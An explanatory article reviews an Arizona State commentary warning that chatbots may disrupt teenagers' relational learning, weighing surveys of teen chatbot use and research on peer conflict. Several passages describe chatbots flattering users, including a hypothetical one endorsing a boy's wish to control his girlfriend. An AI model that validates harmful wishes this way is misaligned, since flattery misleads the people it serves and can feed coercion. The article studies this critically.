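# Arizona State University's 2026 warning that AI chatbots may harm teenagers' emotional development

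## What did the Arizona State researchers publish, and what does it rest on?

In 2026 the medical journal *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health* published "How interactional AI may alter adolescent relational learning and mental health" (DOI 10.1016/S2352-4642(26)00166-5), an article by three Arizona State University researchers and two high-school students. It concerns teenagers who ask an AI chatbot what to do about a friend, a parent or a boyfriend. The authors argue that people learn to get on with each other largely in their teens, through conversations that are often awkward or painful. They say a teenager who talks to a chatbot instead may never get that practice, or may come away with a false idea of how people behave. They also see benefits in chatbots, particularly for teenagers who have trouble getting help anywhere else.

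Arizona State publicised the article on 29 June 2026, and within days the story had run in English, Spanish and German. This account of the article's contents is based on the university's release, ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows*.

The authors use "interactional AI" to mean any AI system that people converse with, including both general-purpose chatbots and AI companions. A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, will converse on any subject. An AI companion is a chatbot that its maker designed, or its user has adopted, mainly as a friend, partner or character to talk to. Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots* gives Character.AI, Replika and Kindroid as examples. Some researchers name the two separately, as Kim (2025) does in a paper on 11- to 15-year-olds. The Arizona State release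 lists ChatGPT, Replika, Claude and Character.AI together under a headline about "companionship".

ASU News reported that 64% of American adolescents use interactional AI, but that figure, from the Pew Research Center, covers every use of a chatbot, including shortening an essay. Pew found that 12% of teenagers go to chatbots for emotional support or advice, as Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) notes.

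Relational learning, the other term in the title, means learning the skills of close relationships, such as settling a conflict, seeing the other person's side and setting a boundary. Thao Ha, the article's lead author, illustrated it at a conference panel in March 2026, available as the Center for the Developing Adolescent's *Adolescence, AI, and the Future of Authentic Human Connection*. Ha has filmed teenage couples talking about jealousy. Some dismiss the subject, some open with an accusation, and a few admit that they sometimes feel jealous and talk it through. Each partner has to respond to what the other does, by giving in or protesting, and the exchange continues from there. Ha calls these moves "micro-responses" and thinks practising them gives a person "a menu" of reactions that lasts into adult life. A teenager can describe jealousy to a chatbot but can't practise being jealous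 with it, because it has no ex-girlfriend or Instagram account to argue over.

### The authors and the teenagers who advised them

Ha is an associate professor of psychology and has studied teenage couples for about 20 years. Ha's research group, the @HEART Lab, describes on its website a project in which 99 dating couples came to the university and discussed a conflict while researchers observed them. The team also measured stress hormones in the couples' saliva and recorded their brain activity during a computer game, then followed them for 12 weeks with short surveys on their phones. Other projects on the site deal with dating abuse by phone, discrimination, the move from school to college, and touch in virtual reality. None of the descriptions mentions a chatbot. The group knows a great deal about how teenagers treat each other, but the article's evidence on how they treat chatbots comes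 from other people's surveys and from what teenagers told the researchers.

The other university authors are Jennifer Figueroa, a doctoral student, and Taren McGray, a postdoctoral researcher. Two more authors, Jessica Ramirez and Susana Ortega, aged 16 and 17, go to high school in Tucson and sit on the researchers' youth advisory board. Medical journals rarely name schoolchildren as authors, and their inclusion here reflects what the students contributed. Students met the researchers and described how they and their friends take personal and often delicate relationship problems to AI. Some thought that age verification, the usual proposal for keeping children off such products, neither works nor meets their needs. One said there was "almost no way not to use it anymore", which makes it hard to use AI deliberately.

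According to ASU News, Ortega was surprised that so many of the others shared the worry that AI was replacing human connection. It is hard to know how much weight to give that agreement, because the release doesn't include how many students took part, how the researchers chose them or what they asked. Teenagers who volunteer to advise a relationship laboratory may well care more about relationships than their classmates do, and people who discuss a question as a group tend to converge. Meetings like these are good for learning how teenagers experience something and for finding cases no adult would have thought of, but researchers can't use them to measure how common those cases are.

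### Two risks

The authors call their first concern "relational displacement", in which a teenager talks to an AI instead of a person. They argue that young people who avoid hard discussions with friends, family or partners may lose chances to build the skills that help protect against depression, anxiety and loneliness. The teenagers gave examples of going to a chatbot for validation after a row with a boyfriend or girlfriend, and of asking it for homework help when they might have messaged a classmate.

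These examples differ in what a teenager may miss. After an argument, it is a difficult conversation like those Ha's couples had on film. With homework, it is the easy, everyday contact with classmates that friendships often grow out of. The authors claim only that such substitutions could reduce everyday opportunities for connection. Homework help could also have the opposite effect. A table of potential benefits in *Adolescent Health and Generative AI* (2026) includes the possibility that AI takes over tedious work and leaves adolescents freer for more important learning, including social learning. Whether homework help reduces a teenager's time with other people or frees up time for them depends on what the teenager does next, which can't be known from an anecdote about the homework alone.

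The authors use the term "maladaptive relational learning" for the danger that teenagers pick up unrealistic or unhealthy expectations of people from chatbots, which respond at once and usually with approval. A chatbot may confirm a rigid or unhealthy idea that a teenager already holds about relationships. Teenagers who grow used to instant, approving replies may also start to expect them from friends and partners, who have other commitments and their own opinions. The authors think this could entrench bad patterns over time and leave young people more vulnerable to rejection, dating violence and mental health problems. Ortega said that people who get "full satisfaction on everything" never learn from an obstacle.

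At the March panel, Ha described how a flattering chatbot might contribute to dating violence. In the example, a boy tells a chatbot that he would like a bit more control over whom his girlfriend talks to. If the chatbot endorses the wish, he returns to the relationship more confident in that wish, and Ha sees this as the start of a coercive cycle that researchers on partner violence already know. The mechanism is plausible, and Ha has the background to recognise it, but it is hypothetical. Ha described no recorded case in which a chatbot's reply had this effect.

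Either danger, displacement or maladaptive learning, could occur without the other. A chatbot that gave faultless advice and told users plainly when they were wrong would teach nothing maladaptive, but a teenager could still spend an evening consulting it instead of calling a girlfriend. A company could therefore stop its chatbot from flattering users without reducing displacement. A teenager who sees friends as much as ever, but takes every quarrel to a chatbot that always takes the teenager's side, has lost no conversations and may still be acquiring a poor idea of what other people owe them.

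### What the authors grant, and what they ask for

The authors do not ask teenagers to stop using AI. They accept that it can give accessible information and guidance to young people who live in rural areas, are disabled or LGBTQIA+, or have little access to counselling. One teenager told them that AI is "cheaper than a therapist" and available to people who might never look for help. Ha went further in March, saying that for some young people AI "can be a lifesaver", and complained that Arizona's public schools do almost nothing for social and emotional development.

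In the same answer, Ha said that young people who feel unseen and unheard might quickly become dependent on AI. Plenty of teenagers must belong to both groups, since having no one to talk to can make a chatbot helpful but also easy to rely on too much. The worry about displacement applies less clearly to them, because a gay teenager in a small town who has told nobody has no conversation for a chatbot to displace, at least not yet. The worry about distorted expectations is, if anything, stronger, because such a teenager has fewer people around whose behaviour would correct the chatbot's example. Ha said that AI need not be bad for everybody, and that researchers have to work out whom it helps, why and in which contexts.

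The researchers want AI that prompts teenagers to reflect and then steers them towards other people, and they think a design that takes account of adolescent development could do this. They also want more research into how conversations with AI affect young people's development over time. They ask schools, communities and policymakers to fund relationship education and counselling, and to give teenagers more chances to talk openly about relationships. This last group of requests hardly depends on the warning, because a school with a good counsellor would be better off than one without, even if chatbots turned out to be harmless. The request for different chatbots makes sense only if the present ones do some damage or miss some opportunity.

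### A study or an argument?

The headline on the university's release ends with "study shows", but ASU News reported no sample, measurement or result for the *Lancet* article. The figures in the release come from surveys by Pew and by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy organisation in Washington, and the rest consists of developmental psychology, the teenagers' testimony and the authors' reasoning. Disabled World's *AI Companions May Stunt How Teens Learn Relationships* (2026), a repost of the release with an editor's additions, describes "a peer-reviewed commentary" in its summary, but the label above the summary reads "Research, Study, Analysis". Neither outlet gave the journal's own category for the piece, so "commentary" fits but is unconfirmed.

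It would also be consistent with an earlier piece by Ha and McGray in the same journal, about teenagers who harass, monitor or coerce their partners online. ASU News' *ASU professor confronts a hidden global crisis* (2025) presented that piece as "a call to action", not as a study.

Researchers have decent reasons to publish an argument before the data exist. Nick Allen, a clinical psychologist at the University of Oregon who sat on the March panel with Ha, estimated that a conventional research project takes six or seven years from idea to outcome, while AI products change from month to month. Hopelab's *We Still Have Time* cites a University of North Carolina review that found research on adolescents and AI "in its earliest stages". Most of the developmental work concerns education, and less than 15% of it addresses mental health. A commentary can tell other researchers what to measure.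 Peer review offers some reassurance about its reasoning, because other specialists found it worth publishing, but doesn't establish whether the harm occurs.

The wording of the warning became firmer as it spread, starting with the university's own press release. The article's title, which the education news site EducationHQ printed in full, uses "may alter", which leaves open whether the change is for the worse. The release opens with the claim that the technology "could disturb" how young people learn, and its headline uses "poses risks".

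Beech's story for the agency Talker News, *Study warns chatbots pose mental health risk to teens*, opened by stating without qualification that chatbots "pose a risk to teenagers' mental health". Most of the original hedges appear further down, but people remember the lead. Beech also presented the article's closing sentence, which the authors wrote jointly, as a remark by Ha. Columbia Gorge News ran the same copy, so its story is not an independent report of the claim. In Spain, Europa Press' *Los adolescentes ya usan la IA para pedir consejos sobre amor* (2026) reported that the researchers had "detected" two important risks, which implies that the risks exist, while the release says only that the researchers highlighted them.

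The Austrian agency pressetext dropped the "may". Its report, *KI entfremdet viele Kinder und Jugendliche* ("AI is alienating many children and young people"), says that those who take such questions to AI rather than to their parents lose the ability to form and keep relationships. The subheading adds that chatbots that replace people wreck real relationships. The Arizona State article makes neither claim in that form, and it is about adolescents, while pressetext also included younger children.

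This is not unique to Arizona State. In April 2026, NBC Palm Springs covered a piece on teenagers and chatbots in another medical journal, *JAMA Pediatrics*. In *The Robot Friend?* (2026), the station called the piece a "perspective" in the first sentence and a "study" in the headline. A count of the "studies" warning about teenagers and AI is likely to include several opinion pieces.

### The argument as a chain

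Without its hedges, the case that Ha and the other authors make comes down to four claims:

1. Teenagers take relationship matters to chatbots.
2. People learn relationship skills through difficult exchanges with other people.
3. Chatbots remove the difficulty or replace the exchange.
4. Mental health and later relationships suffer as a result.

The warning depends on all of these assumptions. If few teenagers confided in chatbots, the harm would be real but rare. If people learned to handle conflict just as well by watching their parents or thinking it over alone, missing a quarrel would do little harm. And if teenagers who consult a chatbot still have the conversation afterwards, perhaps more calmly, they have used the chatbot to rehearse.

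The evidence for these claims is uneven. Surveys support the claim that teenagers take relationship matters to chatbots. In one by the Center for Democracy & Technology, reported by ASU News, 42% had turned to a chatbot about friendship and 19% about romance. The idea that difficult exchanges teach relationship skills can draw on research in Ha's own field. Ha told the March panel that in the laboratory's data, how teenagers learn to resolve conflicts and set boundaries matters a lot for the quality of their later relationships and for their mental health. Ha had been more tentative eight years earlier. In ASU Now's *Not just a summer fling* (2018), the idea that early romances carry forward into later, more committed relationships was "just starting to be tested". Even a solid link between early skills and later relationships would not show that practice makes the difference. A 16-year-old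 who settles arguments well may do so because of temperament or a calm family, and would then probably settle them well at 26 too, with or without the practice.

The release supports its claim about how chatbots affect these exchanges with the teenagers' examples and reasoning. The authors' two risks correspond to the two halves of the claim joined by "or". Displacement means the exchange never takes place, while maladaptive learning results from an exchange with the difficulty removed. The anecdote about a teenager who sought validation after a row shows that the teenager turned to the chatbot first, but not whether the couple talked the next day.

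The claim that mental health and later relationships suffer is, for now, an inference from the other three claims. The release does not compare teenagers who confide in chatbots with those who do not. When it came out, Ha's team was still recruiting 300 adolescents and their romantic partners for an 18-month study of when digital interactions help or harm them.

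## How many teenagers take personal matters to chatbots?

The share of young Americans who have brought something personal to an AI is 12%, 19%, 42% or 72%, depending on the survey. These results conflict less than they seem to because the researchers asked about different things, from a single chat with an AI character to getting emotional support. In one survey, they asked students about their friends as well as themselves. Arizona State cited that survey and one other to show how common the behaviour is.

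### The two surveys in the university's release

The 64% comes from a Pew survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted online between 25 September and 9 October 2025. Pew asked whether they ever use a chatbot "like ChatGPT, Copilot or Character.ai", then asked those who do which of eight listed purposes they had ever used one for. McClain, Anderson and colleagues reported in *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) that 57% of all teenagers had used a chatbot to search for information, 54% to get help with schoolwork, 16% for casual conversation and 12% to "get emotional support or advice".

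The 12% may be too low. A girl who asks ChatGPT whether her boyfriend's text sounds angry might not call that emotional support, though it is the kind of question the Arizona State authors have in mind. Pew also reached the teenagers through their parents, 58% of whom said they would not be okay with their child getting emotional support from a chatbot. Some teenagers may therefore not have admitted to it. Black teenagers were more likely to have sought this kind of support (21%) than White teenagers (8%).

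The 42% for friendship and 19% for romance come from the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), which is based on a survey of 1,030 American high school students (grades 9 to 12) between June and August 2025. The figures count students who said that "they or a friend of theirs" had interacted with AI in these ways during the past school year. A student who had never used a chatbot could truthfully say yes because a friend had, so both figures overstate the share of teenagers who do these things themselves.

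A rough calculation shows how much the wording can matter. If one teenager in eight has used a chatbot as a companion, and those teenagers are scattered at random, the chance that a student or at least one of three close friends has done so is 1 − (7/8)⁴, or about 41%. So the 42% is consistent with a personal rate close to the 12% that Pew found for emotional support. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because friends tend to have similar habits and don't always tell each other about them, but the survey can't show how much higher.

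The two figures also describe something narrower than "friendship" and "romance" suggest. The 42% is for using AI "as a friend/companion" and the 19% is for having a romantic relationship with it, so neither covers asking for advice about a human friend or partner. Ha and the other authors would have found a closer match in the same table, where 43% of students said that they or a friend had sought advice on relationships with friends, family or romantic partners. Like the other two, that figure counts friends' use as well as the students' own.

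The qualification was easy to find. The Center for Democracy and Technology's press release, *CDT Survey Research Finds Use of AI in K-12 Schools*, has "they or someone they know" in its subheading. The headline of Michigan Public's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship* (2025) continues "or knows someone who has".

Laird and colleagues asked students how often they themselves have back-and-forth conversations with AI. About two-thirds had done so, and 56% of those did so at least once a week, but these figures include conversations about homework. Among students who talk to AI for personal reasons, 31% do so on a device or software their school provided.

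### A broad definition of "companion"

The highest figure commonly cited comes from Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that advises families on media and technology. In *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, Robb and Mann (2025) surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. They found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once and that 52% did so regularly, defined as a few times a month or more.

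Before answering, the teenagers read a definition that described AI companions as "like digital friends or characters" and gave chatting about one's day as an example of their use. ChatGPT and Claude could count if the teenager used them as companions. Robb and Mann told respondents to leave out homework helpers and voice assistants, but some probably counted ordinary use anyway. About five months later, Pew found that only 64% of teenagers used chatbots at all. In Robb and Mann's survey, 46% of teenagers said they used or viewed AI companions as a tool or program.

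Their more specific questions produced much lower numbers. A third of all teenagers used AI companions for some kind of social interaction or relationship. Practising conversation was the most common use, at 18%, while 9% treated the AI as a friend or best friend and 8% used it for romantic or flirtatious exchanges. The figure for emotional or mental health support was 12%, the same as in Pew's survey. Because the two surveys asked similar questions of separate samples, their agreement is good reason to believe that about one teenager in eight was using AI for emotional support in 2025. A Rithm Project survey cited by Hopelab found 18% for the looser category of "personal and relational support".

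Robb and Mann also came closest to asking whether AI companions displace people. Among teenagers who had used an AI companion, 33% had chosen it "instead of a real person" for something important or serious. About half of that group had done so once or twice, while 12% of all users did so occasionally and 4% frequently. Since users made up 72% of the sample, about 24% of all teenagers surveyed had done so at least once and about 3% did so frequently.

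Common Sense Media recommends that nobody under 18 use AI companions, but some of its own survey results are reassuring. Of the teenagers who had used a companion, 80% spent more time with friends than with the AI, and 6% spent more time with the AI.

### Help with bad feelings

In November 2025 the research organisation RAND asked 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 whether they had used a chatbot for advice or help when "feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed". RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reported that 19.2% had, up from 13.1% in a similar survey a year earlier. Almost the same share, 19.8%, had received counselling from a mental health professional.

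The researchers call this "mental health advice", but their question also covers much ordinary teenage trouble, such as a boy asking a chatbot what to do when he is angry after a row with his girlfriend. RAND's question therefore fits the Arizona State warning better than Pew's does, but the survey's age range fits less well. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), the journal article on the RAND survey, found that the odds of having sought such advice were 3.65 times as high at 18 to 21 as at 12 to 14, so the figure for those under 18 must be below 19.2%. In Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), which reports a February 2026 survey, the share among young adults was also well above the 12% for teenagers.

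Only about 43% of users sought such advice at least monthly, or 8% of everyone surveyed. Nearly 92% of users found the advice somewhat or very helpful, so the practice will probably keep growing whether or not the advice is good.

Among users, 63% had told nobody that they asked a chatbot. McBain and colleagues asked about disclosure of the chatbot use, so the figure doesn't show whether these teenagers also confided in other people about their problems. A teenager can talk to a best friend about a break-up without mentioning that they asked ChatGPT about it first. The secrecy makes the practice hard to measure, since parents and friends often don't know about it.

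The newest survey has the highest figure for personal use. For *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), Common Sense Media surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of those who used AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. The share rose with age, from 29% of users aged 9 to 12 to 48% of those aged 16 and 17. Among all the children surveyed, the share was about 32%.

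This is well over double Pew's 12% from five months earlier, and growth is unlikely to explain all of the difference. Common Sense Media asked about "personal problems", which covers more than Pew's "emotional support". Pew also asked a yes-or-no question, while Common Sense Media asked how often and offered answers that went down to less than once a month. That lowest answer accounts for 14 of the 37 percentage points. Only 13% of AI users discussed personal problems with AI weekly or more.

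In the same survey, children said whom they would go to first with their feelings or personal problems if they had the choice. Most (56%) chose a trusted adult, 32% chose a friend and 5% chose a chatbot. Among children who often felt lonely, 14% chose a chatbot.

### What the devices recorded

All these figures depend on what young people remember and are willing to admit. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, 2026) instead used records from Aura, an app that parents install to monitor their children's devices. The records covered 6,488 children aged 4 to 17 between September 2024 and April 2025. Among those aged 15 to 17, 50.4% had used a generative AI app, as had 42.0% of those aged 13 and 14. These shares are lower than Pew's 64%, but the records are several months older.

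The median user spent 0.18 minutes a day, or about 11 seconds, on generative AI. A few heavy users raised the average to 2.37 minutes, and one child averaged nearly three hours. For every 100 minutes on social apps, the children spent about a minute and a half on generative AI.

Apps sold as companions had few users. ChatGPT reached 25% of the whole sample, compared with 2.7% for PolyBuzz, the most popular companion app, and 2.0% for Character.AI. At most 6.5% of the sample used any of the seven companion apps on the researchers' list, since that total counts children who used several apps more than once. This is far below the 72% in Robb and Mann's survey, even allowing for the younger children in the sample, and suggests that most of the "companions" in that survey were general-purpose chatbots or something a teenager had tried briefly.

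The records also have gaps. They mostly count time spent typing, so a teenager who types one line and reads the reply for five minutes hardly registers. They come only from families who chose to monitor their children, and software that parents install at home is unlikely to cover a school laptop. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 44% of children who used AI did so on a school computer or tablet. Minutes are also a poor measure of what worries Ha. Asking a chatbot whether to forgive a friend takes well under a minute, but it replaces a conversation if the teenager would otherwise have called the friend.

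A second study of Aura users, *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* by Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, collected messages from 3,363 young people between January and September 2025. An AI model sorted the messages by theme after people had checked its coding on a sample. Each record covered everything one child typed into one app on one day, and could have several themes. In 62% of records, the child used the AI as a tool, for example to solve a maths problem. Friend-like conversation appeared in 6%, romantic role-play in 8% and sexual role-play in 15%.

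These figures are shares of days, so a few frequent users have a large effect on them. A child who used an app on 200 days counts fifty times as much as one who used it on four days, the median. The study can't show what percentage of teenagers role-play a romance, but it records behaviour they might not admit to in a survey. Romantic and sexual role-play made up a larger share of use among younger children than among older ones, the reverse of the age pattern the surveys found for emotional support. In Contemporary Pediatrics' *Anne Maheux, PhD, discusses trends in youth adoption of generative AI* (2026), Maheux suggested that the small group of heavy users may be at greater risk if long exposure proves harmful.

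### From any use to use in place of a person

| What young people reported | Share | Ages | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a chatbot at all | 64% | 13–17 | McClain and colleagues, autumn 2025 |
| Have discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | about 32% | 9–17 | Common Sense Media, March 2026 |
| Have asked a chatbot for help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19% | 12–21 | RAND, November 2025 |
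| Have got emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 12% | 13–17 | McClain and colleagues, autumn 2025 |
| Would take feelings or personal problems to a chatbot first | 5% | 9–17 | Common Sense Media, March 2026 |
| Have chosen an AI companion over a person for something serious, at least once | about 24% | 13–17 | Robb and Mann, spring 2025 |
| Do so frequently | about 3% | 13–17 | Robb and Mann, spring 2025 |

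The warning about relational displacement depends on the row about choosing an AI companion over a person to discuss a serious matter. The 24% is enough to warrant concern, but it includes teenagers who did this only once. Robb and Mann did not ask what the matter was (it could have been a quarrel with a friend or a worrying rash) or whether the teenager later talked to someone about it. Maladaptive relational learning can occur even if teenagers talk to people as much as before, so the relevant rows for that risk are those on personal problems, bad feelings and emotional support, which range from 12% to about 32%.

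## Do teenagers need conflict to learn how relationships work?

Several long-term studies support the idea that teenagers who form good friendships tend to have better relationships as adults. It is much less certain that they need arguments to develop those relationships, which is an assumption behind the Arizona State warning.

"Conflict" has a milder meaning in this research than in ordinary speech. Laursen and Hafen (2009), in *Future Directions in the Study of Close Relationships*, define it as disagreement, expressed in opposing views or behaviour. Anger and aggression may accompany it but aren't part of the definition, so two friends who want to see different films are in conflict even if they settle it in ten seconds. How the disagreement goes matters more. In a constructive conflict, both people stay calm or friendly and negotiate a fair result. In a coercive one, tempers rise and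 somebody wins by pressure. Many disagreements are neither, and end when one person drops the subject or walks off.

### Arguing with someone who can leave

Teenagers gradually turn to friends and partners for support they used to get from their parents. *The future is present in the past*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), describes friendships and romances as good practice for dealing with equals.

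The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget argued in 1932 that disagreements with peers are especially useful to children because neither side can impose a result, as Laursen and Hafen recount. A parent can end an argument by taking away the phone, but a friend usually can't. Each child therefore has to state a position and defend it, and may discover that it was wrong. On this view, a disagreement teaches children little unless they discuss it.

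Friends and partners can also leave, so a boy who shouts at his girlfriend risks losing her in a way he usually doesn't when he shouts at his mother. Laursen and Hafen suggest that people may benefit more from conflict in relationships they have chosen, because they can apply the lessons to the next friendship or to a marriage, whereas damaged family bonds are hard to repair. They give no data to support this.

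Teenagers get practice with their parents as well as their friends. Relationships with parents also become more equal, and adolescents report more conflict with parents than with peers, according to *The Role of Agreeableness, Neuroticism, and Relationship-Specific Features*. In the same study, peers who saw more of each other also disagreed more. A teenager who reports few arguments may therefore have easy-going friends or may hardly see them, so the number of arguments is a poor measure of how much a teenager is learning.

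### What a disagreement can teach

If a girl is upset because her best friend keeps turning up late, the friend first has to notice that lateness, which seems trivial to her, looks like indifference to the girl who is waiting. Laursen and Hafen review research that links conflict with siblings and friends to a better understanding of other people's feelings. Those studies measured both at the same time, so the link may exist because children who understand others' feelings are better at arguing.

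Next, both girls have to keep their tempers. Strong emotion interferes with thinking, and pressure from one side tends to provoke pressure from the other, so a girl who can't calm down will probably learn little from the rest of the conversation. *Social thinning in a digital age*, a Nuffield Foundation essay by specialists at the mental health charity Anna Freud, lists emotional control among the abilities for which adolescence is a "sensitive period", a stage when experience has an unusually strong influence.

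Then they negotiate. Perhaps the friend promises to text when she is running late, and the girl agrees to stop bringing up last month. The evidence that this kind of exchange improves thinking is fairly good, though it comes mostly from younger children. In an experiment by Azmitia and Montgomery, cited by Laursen and Hafen, preteens who had constructive conflicts with friends tended to solve problems better, particularly when the problems were difficult. But the problems involved scientific reasoning, and learning to work out an experiment with a friend may not make anyone better at sharing that friend with other people. Another study in Laursen and Hafen's review found that children's thinking advanced more after conflict with peers than with parents, largely because the peers more often had to explain and justify themselves.

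Finally, the girls have to become friends again. In the Center for the Developing Adolescent's recording of the March panel on which Ha spoke, Alison Lee of the Rithm Project describes a high-school student who found this step the hardest. After an argument, she didn't know how to begin the conversation that would mend things. The group chat went quiet because her friends had started a new one without her, and she later saw them together on Instagram under the caption "real ones only". She missed the chance to repair the friendship, though no chatbot was involved.

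This account of how teenagers could learn from a quarrel is reasonable, but researchers have mostly studied its steps separately. Laursen and Hafen acknowledge that remarkably little is known about how the effects of conflict differ with age, which is a serious gap for a warning specifically about teenagers.

### Friends at 13 and life at 30

The best long-term evidence comes from Joseph Allen, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, whose team began following 184 young people in 1998, when they were about 13. Much of the team's work concerns "autonomy and relatedness", roughly the ability to hold one's own view with a friend while staying close. In this literature, that is the closest match to the skill that Ha and the other Arizona State authors want teenagers to practise.

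*Early Adolescent Peer Foundations of Late Adolescent and Young Adult Psychological Adjustment* (Chango, Allen and colleagues, 2015) observed participants at 13 and also questioned them and their peers. Those who failed to combine autonomy with closeness became less competent at friendship by 18 (β = −0.20). By 21 they had more symptoms of depression (β = 0.34) and were more withdrawn (β = 0.18). These coefficients are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. A 13-year-old one standard deviation worse at combining autonomy with closeness would, on average, score about a third of a standard deviation higher for depressive symptoms at 21. That difference is noticeable across a population, but it is a poor basis for predicting any one child's outcome.

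The links continue into adult life. *Adolescent Peer Relationship Qualities as Predictors of Long-Term Romantic Life Satisfaction* (Allen, Narr and colleagues, 2019) followed 165 of the participants to age 30. Those who were assertive with peers at 13 and kept strong close friendships at 16 to 18 were more satisfied with their romantic lives at 27 to 30. *Pathways from adolescent close friendship struggles to adult negative affectivity* (Allen, Costello and colleagues, 2024) found that teenagers who struggled to form and keep close friendships were more prone to worry and low mood at 27 to 32, even after the researchers accounted for their earlier symptoms.

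All these papers describe the same people, from one public middle school in the south-eastern United States, so they don't independently confirm each other. Other teams have found similar links, usually weak to moderate. In one such study, described in *Personality Effects on Romantic Relationship Quality through Friendship Quality*, people who resolved conflicts well with friends at 16 had more committed and less hostile romances as young adults.

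Temperament could still explain these links. The Society for Research in Child Development (2019), which publicised the romance study, reported the researchers' caution that they had not established cause.

The measures also have little to do with how often anyone argued. The paper on worry and low mood used three measures on which friends who never argued could have done very well: the closest friend's account of how close they were, the mother's account of whether her child had a friend to confide in, and whether the participant named the same closest friend at 16 and 17.

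*The Adolescent Relational Dialectic and the Peer Roots of Adult Social Functioning* (Allen, Chango and Szwedo, 2014) found that teenagers who resisted their peers' influence were better at staying out of trouble over the long term but had more difficulty forming strong adult friendships. Teenagers whose peers liked their company had better adult relationships but drank more. The participants whose parents rated them most successful at 23 had both resisted peer influence and been liked as companions, which suggests that standing up to friends is useful mainly to teenagers who can also keep those friendships.

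### What Ha found in teenage couples

Ha's own research is about romance, where the evidence is less clear. *Do Conflict Resolution and Recovery Predict the Survival of Adolescents' Romantic Relationships?* (Ha, Overbeek and colleagues, 2013) studied 80 Dutch couples with an average age of 15. Each couple picked two things they quarrelled about from a list that included jealousy, lateness and parents who disliked the partner. They discussed each one on camera for four minutes. Then a knock on the door signalled that they had 30 seconds left to settle it. Observers recorded the emotions each partner showed during the argument, after the knock and in a later chat about happy memories.

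Contrary to the researchers' expectations, couples who resolved conflicts well, or recovered from them quickly, didn't stay together longer. By the last follow-up, three years after the first visit, 68 of the 80 couples had split up, and neither ability reliably predicted which ones. Ha and colleagues suggested that teenagers date more for company and excitement than for a shared future, so handling conflict well may not yet affect whether their relationships last.

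The result is weaker evidence against Ha's present argument than it first appears. The study had so few couples that it could easily have missed a useful effect. Its estimate for boys' constructive problem-solving was compatible with anything from less than half the risk of a break-up to about a fifth more. Boys who showed more positive emotion after the knock did seem less likely to split up, as expected (a hazard ratio of 0.53, where 1 would mean no difference), but this result missed the strict threshold the researchers had set because they were running many tests. More importantly, staying with the same person from 15 to 18 is an odd test of what somebody has learned. A girl may learn a lot from a bad relationship, including when to end it, and the analysis did not follow her into the next one.

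A later study fits less well with Ha's example of the boy whose chatbot encourages him to control his girlfriend. Ha, Kim and McGill (2019), in *When conflict escalates into intimate partner violence*, filmed 91 couples aged 13 to 18 and tested whether coercion explained how early conflict grew into violence. In theory, one partner becomes hostile and the other gives in, which encourages more hostility. The data did not support this. Couples with more conflict at the start were quicker to stop being positive with each other during the filmed discussions, and that predicted the conflict and violence that the girls later reported.

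Heyman and Lorber (2026) observed 209 teenage couples, and their analyses gave more support to the coercion theory, so the question is open. A boy may also control his girlfriend in ways that don't show up in a few minutes of film. Still, the 2019 result suggests that staying warm is the most valuable skill in a quarrel, and that a couple can fail at this without either partner bullying the other.

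According to the University of Virginia's *Having a Teen ‘Bestie’ Can Predict Satisfaction in Adult Romantic Relationships*, Allen thinks teenage romances are too unstable to be the best training for later relationships, and how much participants dated as teenagers did not predict their romantic satisfaction as adults. If Allen is right, a teenager who asks a chatbot about a best friend may have more to lose than one who asks about a boyfriend.

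### Is less conflict worse?

The idea that teenagers need conflict can mean that well-handled conflict helps, that some conflict is necessary, or that having less conflict does harm. The evidence is best for the first. Laursen and Hafen write that conflict linked to good outcomes is invariably constructive, and they know of no evidence that coercive conflict does any good. Constructive disagreements with parents, for example, are linked to higher self-esteem and a better ability to see other people's point of view. Most of this evidence is correlational, but it comes from families as well as friendships and covers several benefits.

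It is harder to say whether some conflict is necessary. Laursen and Hafen reason that people who avoid every disagreement must suppress their own needs, which makes their relationships less close. They hypothesize that the first few constructive conflicts bring most of the benefit and later ones add little.

The closest test is *The Correlates of Conflict* (Adams and Laursen, 2007), which surveyed 469 people aged 11 to 18 about disagreements with their mothers, fathers and best friends. Among those in better relationships, moderate conflict was associated with higher school grades than low conflict was. Among those in poorer relationships, moderate conflict was associated with more delinquency and withdrawal than low conflict, and grades were no better. The study was cross-sectional, so it can't show that arguing raised anyone's grades, and it's unclear why arguing with a best friend would.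 But it gives good reason to doubt any general rule that teenagers benefit from more conflict, or from less.

The claim that less conflict does harm has the weakest support, and much of the evidence points the other way. In a sample of just over 1,000 adolescents described in *Intra- and Inter-Individual Differences in Adolescent Depressive Mood*, those who had more conflict with friends were slightly more depressed, with correlations of 0.12 for boys and 0.20 for girls. Even the larger correlation corresponds to only 4% of the variation in mood. Dotterer, Hoffman and colleagues found that conflict between parents and adolescents in 168 families predicted a relative decline in school achievement two years later. They also found that poor maths grades predicted more conflict in less educated families, so trouble at school may cause some of the conflict rather than result from it.

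A chatbot that prevented an argument might therefore help a teenager in a hostile relationship. The teenagers who lost out would mainly be those in good relationships who already argue very little and then stop altogether. If Laursen and Hafen are right that a few constructive disagreements provide most of the benefit, a girl who still has some with her friends could discuss her other disagreements with a chatbot instead and lose little.

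Teenagers can also learn the wrong things from practice with people. *Beyond delinquency and drug use* (Allen, Costello and colleagues, 2024) found that teenagers whose close friends put heavy pressure on them were more likely to have partners who treated them coercively later. They may have learned from those friends that being pushed around is normal, though the study can't establish that.

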